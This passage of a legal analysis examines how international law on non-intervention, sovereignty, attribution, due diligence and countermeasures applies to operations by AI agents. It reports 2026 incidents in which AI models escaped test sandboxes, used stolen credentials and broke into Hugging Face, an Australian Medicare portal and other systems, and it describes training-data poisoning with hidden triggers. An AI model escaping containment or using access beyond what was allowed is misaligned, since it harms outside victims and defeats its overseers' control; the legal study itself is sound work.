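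The reasoning about force mostly does not carry over to intervention. Buchan accepts that intention is a critical element of the non-intervention rule, and argues that the ban on force is different because it forbids violence, not coercion. New Zealand makes the same distinction in one document, which suggests the difference is deliberate. It counts reasonably expected effects when it assesses force, but requires an intention to deprive a state of control when it assesses intervention.

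It is slightly odd that a state may breach the ban on force, the more serious rule, if its agent accidentally wrecks a foreign power station, but does not breach the ban on intervention if its agent accidentally ruins a foreign election. One defence of this distinction is that an explosion is violent whatever its cause, but that does not address the harm to voters.

Foreseeability still has some use in intervention cases. If a reasonable state would have foreseen that an agent would disable a ministry, that is evidence that the officers foresaw it too. If governments ever adopted a standard based only on effects, foreseeability would also be a sensible way to exclude freak accidents.

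The debate over intent now extends to the sovereignty rule. In EJIL: Talk! in October 2026, van Benthem asks what happens if a state's defensive AI interferes with another state's sovereignty without its deployers' knowledge, and whether the duty to respect sovereignty contains an intent element. Schmitt says it does not. If states decided that it does, claims by the country that lost its land register could fail under both the sovereignty and intervention rules, and requiring intent for intervention would be much harder to justify.

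### Honest mistakes of fact

Sometimes an agent does exactly what the officers ordered, but the officers were wrong about the facts. Suppose analysts conclude that a foreign server belongs to a criminal gang, and the officers tell an agent to wipe it. The server actually holds the neighbouring state's voter register.

Schmitt cites Marko Milanovic's observation that human rights law and the law of armed conflict can excuse a state for such a mistake if it is "honest and reasonable". The law is unsettled elsewhere. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would excuse a state that reasonably but wrongly believed it had to use force in self-defence, but the International Court of Justice seemed to take the opposite view in the Iranian oil platforms case.

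Schmitt would not recognise mistake as a general excuse, because the victim would then have to bear the harm from another state's error. A mistake should matter only if it shows that the state lacked an intent that the rule requires. On this view, wiping the voter register could violate the neighbour's sovereignty, but it would not be intervention, because the officers did not mean to deprive the neighbour of anything.

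The mistake therefore has to be honest but need not be reasonable. An officer who carelessly believes the server belongs to criminals intends no more harm to the neighbour than a careful officer who believes the same thing. But a claim of mistake is harder to believe when the mistake is very careless, and under an accepted-risk standard the claim would not help officers who suspected that the analysts were wrong.

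A mistake about the law is different because it does not remove intent. If the officers know that the server holds the voter register, and destroy it because they wrongly believe the neighbour has no right to hold the vote, they still intended to stop the vote.

The officers might also hit the wrong country, for example if code meant to disrupt one neighbour's election spreads and disrupts another's. In the debate about force, Buchan distinguishes between an intent to use force against a particular state and a general intent to use force. If intervention required intent against a particular state, the second country would have no claim. New Zealand's wording supports that result, because it refers to an intention to deprive "the target state" of control. Requiring only a general intent seems fairer, since the officers intended this kind of harm, though to a different country.

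When the agent itself misidentifies a server, no person has made an honest mistake about that server. The only beliefs a lawyer can examine are those of the people who deployed the agent, including how often they expected it to be wrong. Suppose tests show that a defensive agent misidentifies one server in 50, and that one in ten of the misidentified servers runs an important public service. The chance that any one shutdown disables such a service is then 1/50 × 1/10, or 0.2 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* shutdowns is:

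1 − 0.998ⁿ

| Number of shutdowns | Chance of disabling at least one public service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | More than 99% |

Officers who have read the test report and authorise 3,000 shutdowns know that they will almost certainly disable a public service somewhere, so they can no longer say that they thought it would not happen. Whether this amounts to near-certain knowledge is debatable, because they cannot identify the victim in advance and not every outage is serious enough to be coercive.

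## When is an AI agent's act the act of a state?

An outage is intervention only if a state was responsible for it. International law has no special test for software, so the ordinary attribution rules in the Articles on State Responsibility apply. Brazil's 2021 position, which NATO CCDCOE reproduces, treats those rules as customary law and applies them to states' use of information technology because no special rule for cyberspace has replaced them.

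### The legal routes

Article 4 covers a state's organs, which include its ministries, armed forces, intelligence services, courts, regional governments and even its most junior officials. A group that depends completely on the state also counts as an organ, so the state cannot escape responsibility by leaving it off an official list.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law has given some public power. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests are acts of the state but its ticket sales are not. Nobody has to show that the government controlled a particular arrest. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives the example of a company legally authorised to carry out an offensive cyber operation against another state. The rule is narrow, however, and a law that merely let any company hack back at intruders would not make their attacks acts of the state.

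Under Article 7, a state answers for these organs and bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders, unless their conduct is purely private. In a 1929 case, two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, taken him to their barracks and killed him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means the state had given them. Spain had explained in 1898 that without such a rule, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders.

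The acts of private people are not normally acts of the state. Article 8 makes an exception for those who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák reads these as three separate standards, any one of which is enough. A state gives instructions when it sends someone to do a job, while direction implies that it keeps guiding them as they do it. Lawyers argue mostly about the third standard, control.

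Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts afterwards. In 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran's leaders then decided to keep the hostages to put pressure on the United States, and the International Court of Justice held that this decision made the occupation an act of Iran. Approval alone is not normally enough, because the state has to accept the conduct as its own.

### Effective control and overall control

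In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court accepted that the contras depended heavily on American money and support. It still refused to attribute their abuses to the United States without proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adds that such control includes the power to stop an operation under way.

The appeals chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in the *Tadić* case (1999). Under its "overall control" test, a state must not only finance and equip an armed group but also help plan and supervise the group's military operations, though it need not control each one. But the tribunal was trying an individual, and it used the test to decide whether a conflict was international. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia (2007), the International Court of Justice kept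 effective control as the test for state responsibility because it thought the looser test would make states answer for conduct that was not really their own.

Suppose a state pays a hacking group, supplies it with AI agents and helps plan and supervise its campaigns in general. The group then decides on its own to stop a neighbour's vote count. If the overall control test applied to hackers, the attack would probably be an act of the state. Under the effective control test, it would not be unless the state controlled that particular operation.

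Chatham House (2026) notes that high thresholds of control often make it difficult to attribute the acts of cyber proxies to a state. This is a reasonable complaint, because a government can get much of the benefit of an attack while keeping its control just below the threshold. But the looser test could make a state responsible for an operation it did not know about. An adviser preparing a case for the Court has to assume that the stricter test applies.

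Even when a group's acts fail the strict test for attribution to a state, the state can still be responsible for supporting the group, because that support is always the state's own act, as American support for the contras was. Likewise, a government that gives rebels an AI agent trained to shut down their country's power grid may itself have intervened, no matter who launches the agent.

### Who deployed the agent?

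Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and the entities in Articles 5 and 7 are also natural or legal persons. An AI agent is neither, so it can't be the person whom a state instructs or controls. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), Haataja therefore treats autonomous software as a tool. People gave it a goal and launched it, however freely it chooses its steps, so attribution depends on who those people were and for whom they were acting.

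The effective control test concerns people and should not be applied to the AI agent itself. If it were, a state could escape responsibility by building an agent that nobody could stop. Officers who launch an agent remain responsible for it even if they can no longer contact it.

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, writes that attribution requires human conduct, but an operator who has a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may have no real influence on the result. Boutin therefore looks at the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. If an air defence system fires automatically at incoming threats, for example, the human choice that matters most is the decision to switch it on.

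Within one government this makes no difference to attribution, because the operator and the commander are both organs of the state. It matters more when a ministry buys an agent and the seller's staff run it. If the ministry chose the target and the limits, and the staff only started the program, the injured state can argue that the operation was the ministry's own act under Article 4. It would not then have to prove that the ministry controlled the company. This argument weakens the more the staff decided for themselves.

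Some scholars would treat highly autonomous systems as agents of the state, much like organs, so that Article 7 would cover whatever they did. Boutin finds this problematic because it implies that AI systems are independent subjects. The approach is also unnecessary if the state is already responsible for the acts of the people who deployed the system. Haataja considers whether a state might give its software legal personality to avoid responsibility for its acts. This should not work, because attribution depends on the software's factual link to the state, whatever its status under national law.

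### Five deployments

In the earlier example, an agent ordered only to read an electoral commission's email locked the administrators out and halted the count. Whether this is an act of a state depends on who deployed the agent.

**An intelligence service's own agent.** The halted count is an act of the service's state under Article 4. Schmitt takes the same view of a military unit that uses an autonomous tool, whether or not the unit could have anticipated the consequences. The state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the agent exceeded its orders. Article 7 literally covers only people who exceed their authority, such as an officer who launches the agent without permission. But its reasoning also fits an agent that exceeds its orders, since the state provided the agent and an official used it for official work. The state may still argue that it did not intend to halt the count,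 but that argument concerns breach.

The question is harder when an official uses the agent for private gain. Haataja imagines an official altering Stuxnet so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. The motive is private, but the victim sees a state's software arriving through infrastructure associated with that state. Haataja thinks the act would probably appear official, which would make the state responsible.

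**A contractor's agent.** If a law gives the contractor public power to carry out such operations, Articles 5 and 7 apply and the result is the same. If the contractor has only an ordinary contract, Article 8 applies and Article 7 does not. Attribution then depends on whether halting the count was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

The agent locked the administrators out to keep its access to the email. Because the lockout served the mission, it is an act of the state on Haataja's reasoning. The state could reply that it ordered only espionage, which some governments consider lawful. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally accept the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully.

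The argument for attribution is stronger if the state knew the contractor would use an agent that chose its own methods. Haataja cites James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, for the view that acts incidental to open-ended instructions may be attributable. The state would also be responsible if it had effective control of the whole operation, even if the contractor had ignored a particular instruction. Haataja considers it enough that the state controlled the contractor when the contractor programmed and launched the agent.

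Article 8 does not attribute the contractor's acts to the state if the contractor also uses the agent to steal a business rival's files, or later turns it against a different country for its own purposes. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives similar examples and reaches the same conclusion on both. According to the manual, a state that supplies only malware and encouragement also does not have effective control.

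**A commercial model rented under a false name.** Suppose intelligence officers open an account with an AI company in the name of an invented consultancy and run the agent on the company's model. The operation is still an act of their state under Article 4, because they still work for that state. The company's own conduct is not an act of that state, because the company sold its ordinary service without knowing who the customer was. The company's home state is not responsible for the operation either, though it may have a separate duty to help prevent such harm.

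**A downloaded open-weight model.** Anyone can download and run an open-weight model once its developer publishes it. Officers who download one are in the same legal position as officers who rent one. But a state that publishes such a model is not responsible for everything other people do with it. Suppose a government laboratory releases a model and foreign criminals use it to halt a vote count. The attack might not have happened without the release, which Marques would call factual causation, but the government did not instruct the criminals by publishing the model. The legal position would be different if the government gave the model to hackers and told them which election commission to attack.

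A company may launch an AI agent for its own purposes or lose control of one during a test. The agent's acts are not acts of a state unless a state instructed, directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the acts as its own. Even state ownership of the company is not enough, unless the government used its ownership to bring about the acts or had given the company public powers.

### The 2026 incidents

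Several AI companies disclosed incidents of this last kind in 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating the models. The models escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Associated Press, 2026).

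Two other incidents involving OpenAI became public in September. In the spring, a group of its agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, according to a Reuters report that van Benthem quotes in EJIL: Talk! In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

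Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The Associated Press reports that Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents.

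On the known facts, none of these incidents was intervention. Private companies were running the models, and there is no public evidence that a government instructed or controlled them. Van Benthem observes that the incidents have so far involved relations among companies, or between companies and governments. In the Australian case the victim was a state, but no other state is known to have been responsible. Even if one had been, Australia would have had to show coercion, and a breach with minor effects hardly took away its control of public health insurance.

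If a foreign government's own AI testing institute had run the test, the break-in would have been an act of that state under Article 4, even if every official involved disapproved of it. It might have violated Australia's sovereignty, but it would not have been intervention if nobody meant to coerce Australia. If the government had instead asked a company to break into the portal, Article 8 would have applied.

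To adopt the Medicare breach under Article 11, the US government would have to do something like what Iran did in 1979. It might, for example, take possession of stolen health records and refuse to delete them until Australia agreed to pay more for American medicines. The breach would then be an act of the United States, and the new demand would also be coercion-as-extortion.

American officials have said nothing about these incidents that comes close to adopting the conduct as the state's own. Associated Press reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested the bureau would limit its scrutiny to models created with the intent to commit a crime. Deciding not to prosecute a company is not the same as adopting its conduct. Stan (2026) concludes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent acts without orders. That question mostly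 concerns national law, and a court could hold OpenAI liable without finding that any state had acted.

### Proving who was behind an attack

GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution means tracing an attack to a computer or a group, and political attribution means a government publicly blaming another state. Only legal attribution can establish that a state committed a wrongful act.

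There is no agreed standard of proof. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found "no clear evidence" that the United States had controlled the contras closely enough for them to count as acting on its behalf. In the genocide case, it required fully conclusive evidence because the charge was exceptionally grave. Intervention is a less serious charge, so clear and convincing evidence is a reasonable aim. The evidence can be circumstantial. In 1949, the Court allowed a victim to rely more freely on inference when another state's exclusive control over its own territory made direct proof hard to get, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt.

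After an attack by an AI agent, the injured state has to trace the agent to an account or computer, then to a person, and then to a state. Investigators have traditionally relied on attackers' habits, such as their working hours, the mistakes in their code and the servers they reuse. These clues may be less useful when the attacker is an agent that can work around the clock and write fluently in many languages. Servers can also be ambiguous evidence, because a spy and a criminal may rent them from the same hosting company.

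Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain intelligence service was behind an attack. They then find a coding technique that appears in 90 per cent of that service's attacks. The table shows how much this should change their estimate.

| How often other attackers use the technique | Chance that the service was responsible |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 60% | 14% |

The service's habits are the same in both rows, but the clue loses most of its value because everyone else has learned the same technique from a popular model.

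The break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of what a victim can learn from its own records. The company investigated and published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). But the supposed attacker was a set of runaway agents, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. A government that had seen only the intrusion might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

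### How far a provider's logs help

Officers who rent a commercial model have to send their instructions to the provider's computers, so the provider may have a written record of the order. Investigators of older attacks rarely had such a record, which could help to prove who was responsible and what they intended. The table shows who is likely to hold the best records in each of the five deployments.

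| Deployment | Who holds the best records | What the records may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service's own agent | The service | Very little, but the victim is unlikely to see them |
| Contractor's agent | The contractor and the ministry | Whether an unauthorised act was part of the mission |
| Rented commercial model | The provider | Who was behind the false name |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Whoever ran it | The records may no longer exist |
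| Company's agent with no state behind it | The company | Whether a government had secretly asked for the operation |

A provider's logs identify an account more reliably than they identify the person using it. They may contain payment details and network addresses, but a careful intelligence service can use a front company and rented servers, or steal a real customer's password. The injured state would still need other evidence, such as an intercepted message or a payment it can trace to a ministry. An attacker can also avoid a provider's logs by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers.

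The injured state also depends on the provider to keep the logs and hand them over. Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months. OpenAI was still adding to its account of the Hugging Face incident in late August, when it revealed that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). A provider based in the state that the injured state suspects may never cooperate.

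A company's admission that its own agents caused an attack is fairly credible, because it harms the company. If the company instead blames a foreign government for misusing its product, it may be right, but it has an interest in shifting the blame. The injured state should therefore ask for the company's logs and check them against its own records.

### Is the law harder to apply, or only the facts?

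Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution depends on "identifiable human intent", and that AI agents that defend networks autonomously therefore challenge the foundations of cyber governance. Schmitt answers that autonomy can make it harder to find out who was responsible but does not make legal attribution harder.

Schmitt is right that, for a state's own officials, attribution depends on whom they were acting for, not on what they intended. Boutin, who takes the need for human conduct more seriously than most writers, also finds no gap in state responsibility. In practice, however, a state that cannot prove who attacked it gains little from clear rules on attribution.

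Schmitt's answer is less convincing for contractors. In the genocide case, the Court required a state's instructions to relate to each operation in which violations occurred. If officers tell a contractor to disable a particular server, the operation is clear. But they might tell it to "keep the neighbour's government busy" for a year. If the contractor passes that instruction on to an AI agent, the agent might break into 400 systems that nobody had named. A court could treat the whole year as one operation under open-ended instructions, or it could decide that the state had not ordered any of the intrusions. Human contractors can raise the same problem, but rarely on this scale.

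An agent might also recruit people. Suppose an intelligence service gives its agent a budget, and the agent pays a freelance hacker to halt a vote count. The hacker believes the client is a private company, and no official knows the hacker exists. Article 8 requires the hacker to have acted on the state's instructions. If the agent is only a tool, its message should count as the service's own, just as a letter from a ministry's printer counts as the ministry's. That is the most consistent answer, but it reads "instructions" more broadly than any court has yet had to.

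## What other rules apply, and how may the injured state respond?

It is not intervention if a foreign intelligence service's AI agent only copies files and coerces nobody, or if a company's agent disrupts a public service without any state's direction. A state may still have broken another rule in either case, which matters mainly because it affects how the injured state may respond. Any government may respond to an unwelcome act with unfriendly but lawful measures. Before it does something normally illegal, such as disabling a foreign server, it usually has to show that another state broke the law first.

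### Is unauthorised access enough?

The most obvious alternative to the non-intervention rule is the sovereignty rule, which a state can breach without coercion. States disagree about what counts as a breach, and Britain denies that the rule applies to cyber operations.

France and the African Union use an access test, under which a state violates another's sovereignty as soon as it enters the other's computer systems without permission, even if nothing stops working. France objects to any unauthorised penetration by a state, according to NATO CCDCOE, and Iran has argued for something similar. The African Union's common position treats "any unauthorized access by a State" to infrastructure in another state as unlawful (quoted in *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Opinio Juris, 2024).

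*Tallinn Manual 2.0* and many Western governments use an effects test instead. CCDCOE's *Scenario 08* lists Canada, Germany and the Netherlands among the states that expressly endorse the manual's view, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland among those that partly follow it. According to Schmitt, physical damage clearly counts if it is more than trivial, and most lawyers would also count a permanent loss of function. Damage that forces the victim to replace parts counts too. For example, the oil company Saudi Aramco had to replace hard drives after a 2012 attack that affected 35,000 computers.

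Under the effects test, a state also violates sovereignty if it interferes with or takes over a function that only governments perform, even if it causes no damage. Schmitt imagines an autonomous tool that finds and disrupts the computers of one candidate's campaign, which interferes with the conduct of an election. A police agent that breaks into a criminal's server abroad to collect evidence takes over a law enforcement function of the other state.

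Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that current international law contains no such rule for cyber operations. When NATO accepted the rule in its 2020 doctrine, Britain entered a reservation. Corn and Taylor had argued for a similar view in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* in 2017, when Corn was a senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. They argue that sovereignty is a principle from which states develop specific rules, which differ by domain. Aircraft may not enter foreign airspace without permission, but ships may often pass through foreign waters, and satellites may fly over any country. On this view, sovereignty does not restrict cyber operations until states agree on a rule for them.

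*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues the opposite, that harm cannot be essential, because an unauthorised flight violates sovereignty even though it damages nothing. The example shows that a state can violate sovereignty without causing harm, but it doesn't show that a computer network is more like airspace than like the sea.

Older judgments are better evidence that a rule exists. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the navy later swept the channel without Albania's permission. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. Corn and Taylor reply that such cases involved a substantial military presence. That is true, and how much interference a violation requires is still arguable, but the Court did treat sovereignty as something a state can violate.

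The United States has avoided committing itself. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains this as a trade-off. A strict rule would protect American networks, but it would also restrict American spying, and the United States has been more capable than its rivals. If China caught up, the United States would have more to gain from the rule.

### Spying, stolen models and poisoned data

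An intelligence service that secretly copies a ministry's email breaches sovereignty under the access test, but usually not under the effects test, and never under Britain's view. In 2015, intruders copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. American officials suspected China. Kurosaki recalls that a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the operation "honorable espionage work".

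Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the access test, and that constant spying does not prevent this. China denied responsibility for the theft, and by the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, a state that denies an act does not challenge the rule against it. This argument is less persuasive for spying than for intervention, because spies depend on secrecy and deny everything they do, lawful or not. Victims' reactions are better evidence, and many victims treat spying as a normal part of international relations. But this may be changing. Austria, whose foreign ministry had suffered a large cyberattack, said in a position published in 2024 that industrial cyber espionage could breach sovereignty.

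AI gives states more reason to want protection from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the owner can't recall the copy. The owner still has a working model, though, and has lost only its exclusive use. Kurosaki therefore overstates the loss in arguing that losing weights is worse than losing secret records because the state loses the capability itself. Because the owner's model still works, the theft also normally falls outside the effects test. The analysis is the same if a company owns the weights, because sovereignty also covers private computers on a state's territory.

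Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. Kurosaki reports that an attacker could have poisoned part of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60, and that the hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Suppose a foreign service breaks into a tax authority's servers and poisons the model that approves refunds. Under the access test, the breach occurs on the day of the break-in. Kurosaki argues that under the effects test, the victim may be unable to prove a loss of function until the model fails, perhaps years later.

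The effects test may be slightly more useful than that. Once investigators find the trigger, they can use it to show that the model is already defective, much as a mechanic can find cut brakes before a car crashes. If the authority has to train a new model, it could argue that this is like replacing damaged hardware. But neither argument helps a state that has not yet discovered the poisoning.

The access test also has a gap, because an attacker can poison a dataset without breaking into anything, for example by buying lapsed web addresses from which developers still download material. The African Union's sentence about unauthorised access would not apply, but France could still object because its position also covers "any effects produced on French territory by digital means".

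| Operation by a foreign state | Access test | Effects test | Britain's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a ministry's email | Breach | Usually no breach | No breach |
| Stealing a model's weights | Breach | Usually no breach, because the model still works | No breach |
| Breaking in to poison training data | Breach on entry | Disputed until the model fails | Unlawful only if it amounts to intervention or force |
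| Poisoning data through public websites | No breach by access alone | Disputed until the model fails | Unlawful only if it amounts to intervention or force |

Kurosaki also says that poisoning falls outside Britain's non-intervention rule because it does not take away a state's freedom to choose its policies. That is right in most cases, but not all. If the poisoned model stops every tax refund for a month, as the attacker intended, the state has lost control of a matter it is entitled to decide.

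### The pressure to loosen coercion

A state that rejects the sovereignty rule has fewer remedies when it is the victim. In April 2023, Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones worked together while their AI models were retrained in flight. Kurosaki argues that if another state had poisoned the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for alleging a violation of sovereignty, and therefore none for countermeasures.

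Below the level of force, such a state has to rely mainly on the non-intervention rule, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to define coercion broadly. Corn and Taylor wrote that governments needed to develop that rule further to know when they could take countermeasures. Britain's definition, which refers to a state's "freedom of control", partly develops the rule by covering disruption without a demand.

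Coercion should not be defined so broadly that it covers theft. A government whose military model's weights are stolen can still adopt and carry out any defence policy it likes, even if the policy has become less effective. It therefore keeps control over that policy, though it might argue otherwise. A rival that builds a better aircraft also makes a state's defence policy less effective, and nobody would call that coercion. A very broad definition would restrict Britain's own intelligence services too, which Britain hoped to avoid by rejecting the sovereignty rule.

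Accepting the effects test would be simpler. It would cover operations that cause serious damage without coercion and leave most spying lawful, so Britain would give up relatively little. But it would not cover the theft of model weights, and a state that wants protection against such theft has to accept limits on its own spying.

### Responsibility for harm from a state's territory

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states' rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) traces the idea to older disputes over territory and pollution. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian metal plant had damaged farmland in the United States. The arbitrators decided in 1941 that a state may not allow fumes from its territory to cause significant injury in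 another state.

The best-known statement of the duty comes from the *Corfu Channel* judgment, in which the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Albania was responsible because it must have known about the mines that the British ships hit and had warned nobody, so the Court did not need to decide who had laid them.

The duty is useful when an attacker's identity is uncertain, because the injured state does not have to attribute the attack. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) argue in *The Attribution of Omissions* that governments make this harder than it is. The wrongful conduct is the host state's own failure to act, so the question is what its officials should have done.

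At least a dozen states, including France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland, accept that due diligence is binding in cyberspace, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*. The African Union agrees. Britain, Israel and New Zealand are unconvinced, and Canada is still studying the matter. Sceptics point out that a 2015 UN expert group listed due diligence among its voluntary norms. Kenny (2023) adds that duties of diligence come from particular rules, not from a general duty covering every activity, and that there is too little state practice to support a binding duty in cyberspace.

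States often settle for a voluntary text because some of them refuse to go further, so the voluntary label does not prove that no binding duty exists. Canada says the UN consensus does not rule one out. The United States has not found enough state practice to support a general duty. But it says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it, which in practice is close to what supporters of the duty want.

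Israel makes a different objection, arguing that a government can supervise a polluting power plant, but that cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This argument is good when applied to a criminal with a laptop, but much weaker for a leading AI company, which has a known address and runs its agents in large data centres.

### When a company's agent causes harm abroad

Due diligence is the most relevant rule for the company incidents of 2026, because no state appears to have directed the agents. The first difficulty in applying it is whether the state knew of the intrusion. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, reports that OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in to an Australian government portal only 54 days after it happened. The US government could hardly have stopped an intrusion that the company had not noticed.

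New Zealand would require actual knowledge, but Norway, Austria and others also hold a state responsible for what it should have known. Mario Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission that better technology raises the standard of what a state should know (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, 2026). If so, a government that tests advanced AI models has less excuse for ignorance than one that has never seen them. The African Union also considers a state's technical capabilities and money.

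Ireland's position is especially helpful for AI because it accepts that a state may have to act before any attack if it knows of an identifiable risk. Ireland's example, though, involves people who intend to carry out harmful activities. An AI company does not usually intend its agent to break in, so a lawyer would have to extend the argument to accidents. The extension seems reasonable after several companies have disclosed similar break-ins, because their governments can no longer claim that another was unforeseeable.

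The victim state must also show that the agent's conduct was contrary to that state's rights. This is awkward when a company is responsible, because companies cannot breach the non-intervention rule. Australia's position refers to a state that is aware of an "internationally wrongful act". Read literally, that wording would not cover the break-in that Australia suffered. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* avoids the problem by including private operations with serious consequences. The simplest approach is to ask whether the operation would have violated the victim's rights if the host state had carried it out. Under that test, if an agent stopped an election by accident, the claim would have to rest on the sovereignty rule, because intervention requires intent.

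Finally, the harm usually has to be serious. The Netherlands does not require physical damage, but Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Australian break-in would probably not meet this threshold because its direct effects were only minor, while an agent that disabled hospital records for a week probably would meet it.

If all the conditions are met, the host state must make a reasonable effort, but it does not have to succeed. Austria says the host state must at least notify the injured state. The Netherlands says it may ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, even before anyone knows whether a state is behind the attack. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that the duty covers malfunctions of AI agents as well as their misuse. It recommends testing agents before and after release and keeping enough human oversight of high-stakes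 decisions.

In *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, Okwori (2026) would add a duty to monitor networks. Many governments reject a general duty of this kind, and it would create risks to privacy. A narrower law could require AI companies to isolate dangerous tests, check their agents' logs and report break-ins promptly, which would give the government the information it needs without monitoring everyone's traffic.

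### Must states regulate dangerous AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a broader duty under international law to regulate AI to reduce the risk that it will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

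The argument is useful because due diligence depends on knowledge, and nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. But lawyers disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires. A duty to regulate also does not specify which regulations are enough, so a state could require a few safety tests and say that it had complied.

The argument also offers little help to a state when a company's agent has broken into its portal. Druzin and colleagues are concerned with extinction, and extending the duty they describe to ordinary cyber incidents would require a separate argument. The injured state is better off relying on due diligence, which more governments have accepted and which the state can apply to a particular agent.

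### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

The safest response is retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts that require no proof of a breach. The injured state may expel diplomats, cut off voluntary aid or impose sanctions that break none of its obligations. Kurosaki notes that the United States has used sanctions and criminal charges against state-linked hackers for a decade, but considers these measures inadequate for AI infrastructure because they penalize the hackers only after the fact and cannot recover stolen model weights.

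A countermeasure is stronger because it would normally be illegal. For example, if a state is flooding its neighbour's planning office with false objections, and this amounts to intervention, the neighbour might disable the servers that send them or suspend an unrelated obligation. Schmitt explains that a countermeasure need not involve computers or target the system behind the attack.

The Articles on State Responsibility set several conditions:

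- **An earlier breach by a state.** A countermeasure must respond to another state's wrongful act. Criminals and companies do not commit such acts on their own, but their host state may do so by failing in its duty of due diligence.
- **A lawful purpose.** The injured state may seek to stop the breach or obtain reparation, but not to punish.
- **Notice.** It should first call on the other state to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may act urgently to preserve its rights.
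- **Proportionality.** The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved.
- **No force.** A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force.

Governments disagree about how strictly the notice condition applies to cyber operations. France, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain reject an absolute requirement, because a warning could reveal a secret capability or give the other state time to prepare. This exception is sensible while an attack is in progress, but less convincing when a government has spent weeks planning its response and could easily have given notice.

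States also disagree about who may respond. The injured state clearly may. Estonia has argued that other states may help by taking countermeasures too, but France has rejected this. A small state without cyber forces has good reason to favour Estonia's view, but accepting that view would also allow more governments to join a dispute based on evidence they had not checked.

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it blames the wrong state, or if the other state's act was lawful, its response is unlawful. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that some of its experts would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, but most would not. The risk is especially high after espionage. If France takes countermeasures because another state has entered its network, and a court later adopts the effects test, France will have broken the law.

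The African Union's position may restrict countermeasures further. The Union holds that a state may not exercise enforcement authority on another state's territory in response to unlawful cyber activity there, even if doing so has no harmful effects. Read broadly, this would rule out disabling a foreign server, but it may bar only police operations on foreign territory, which would leave room for other countermeasures.

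### Necessity

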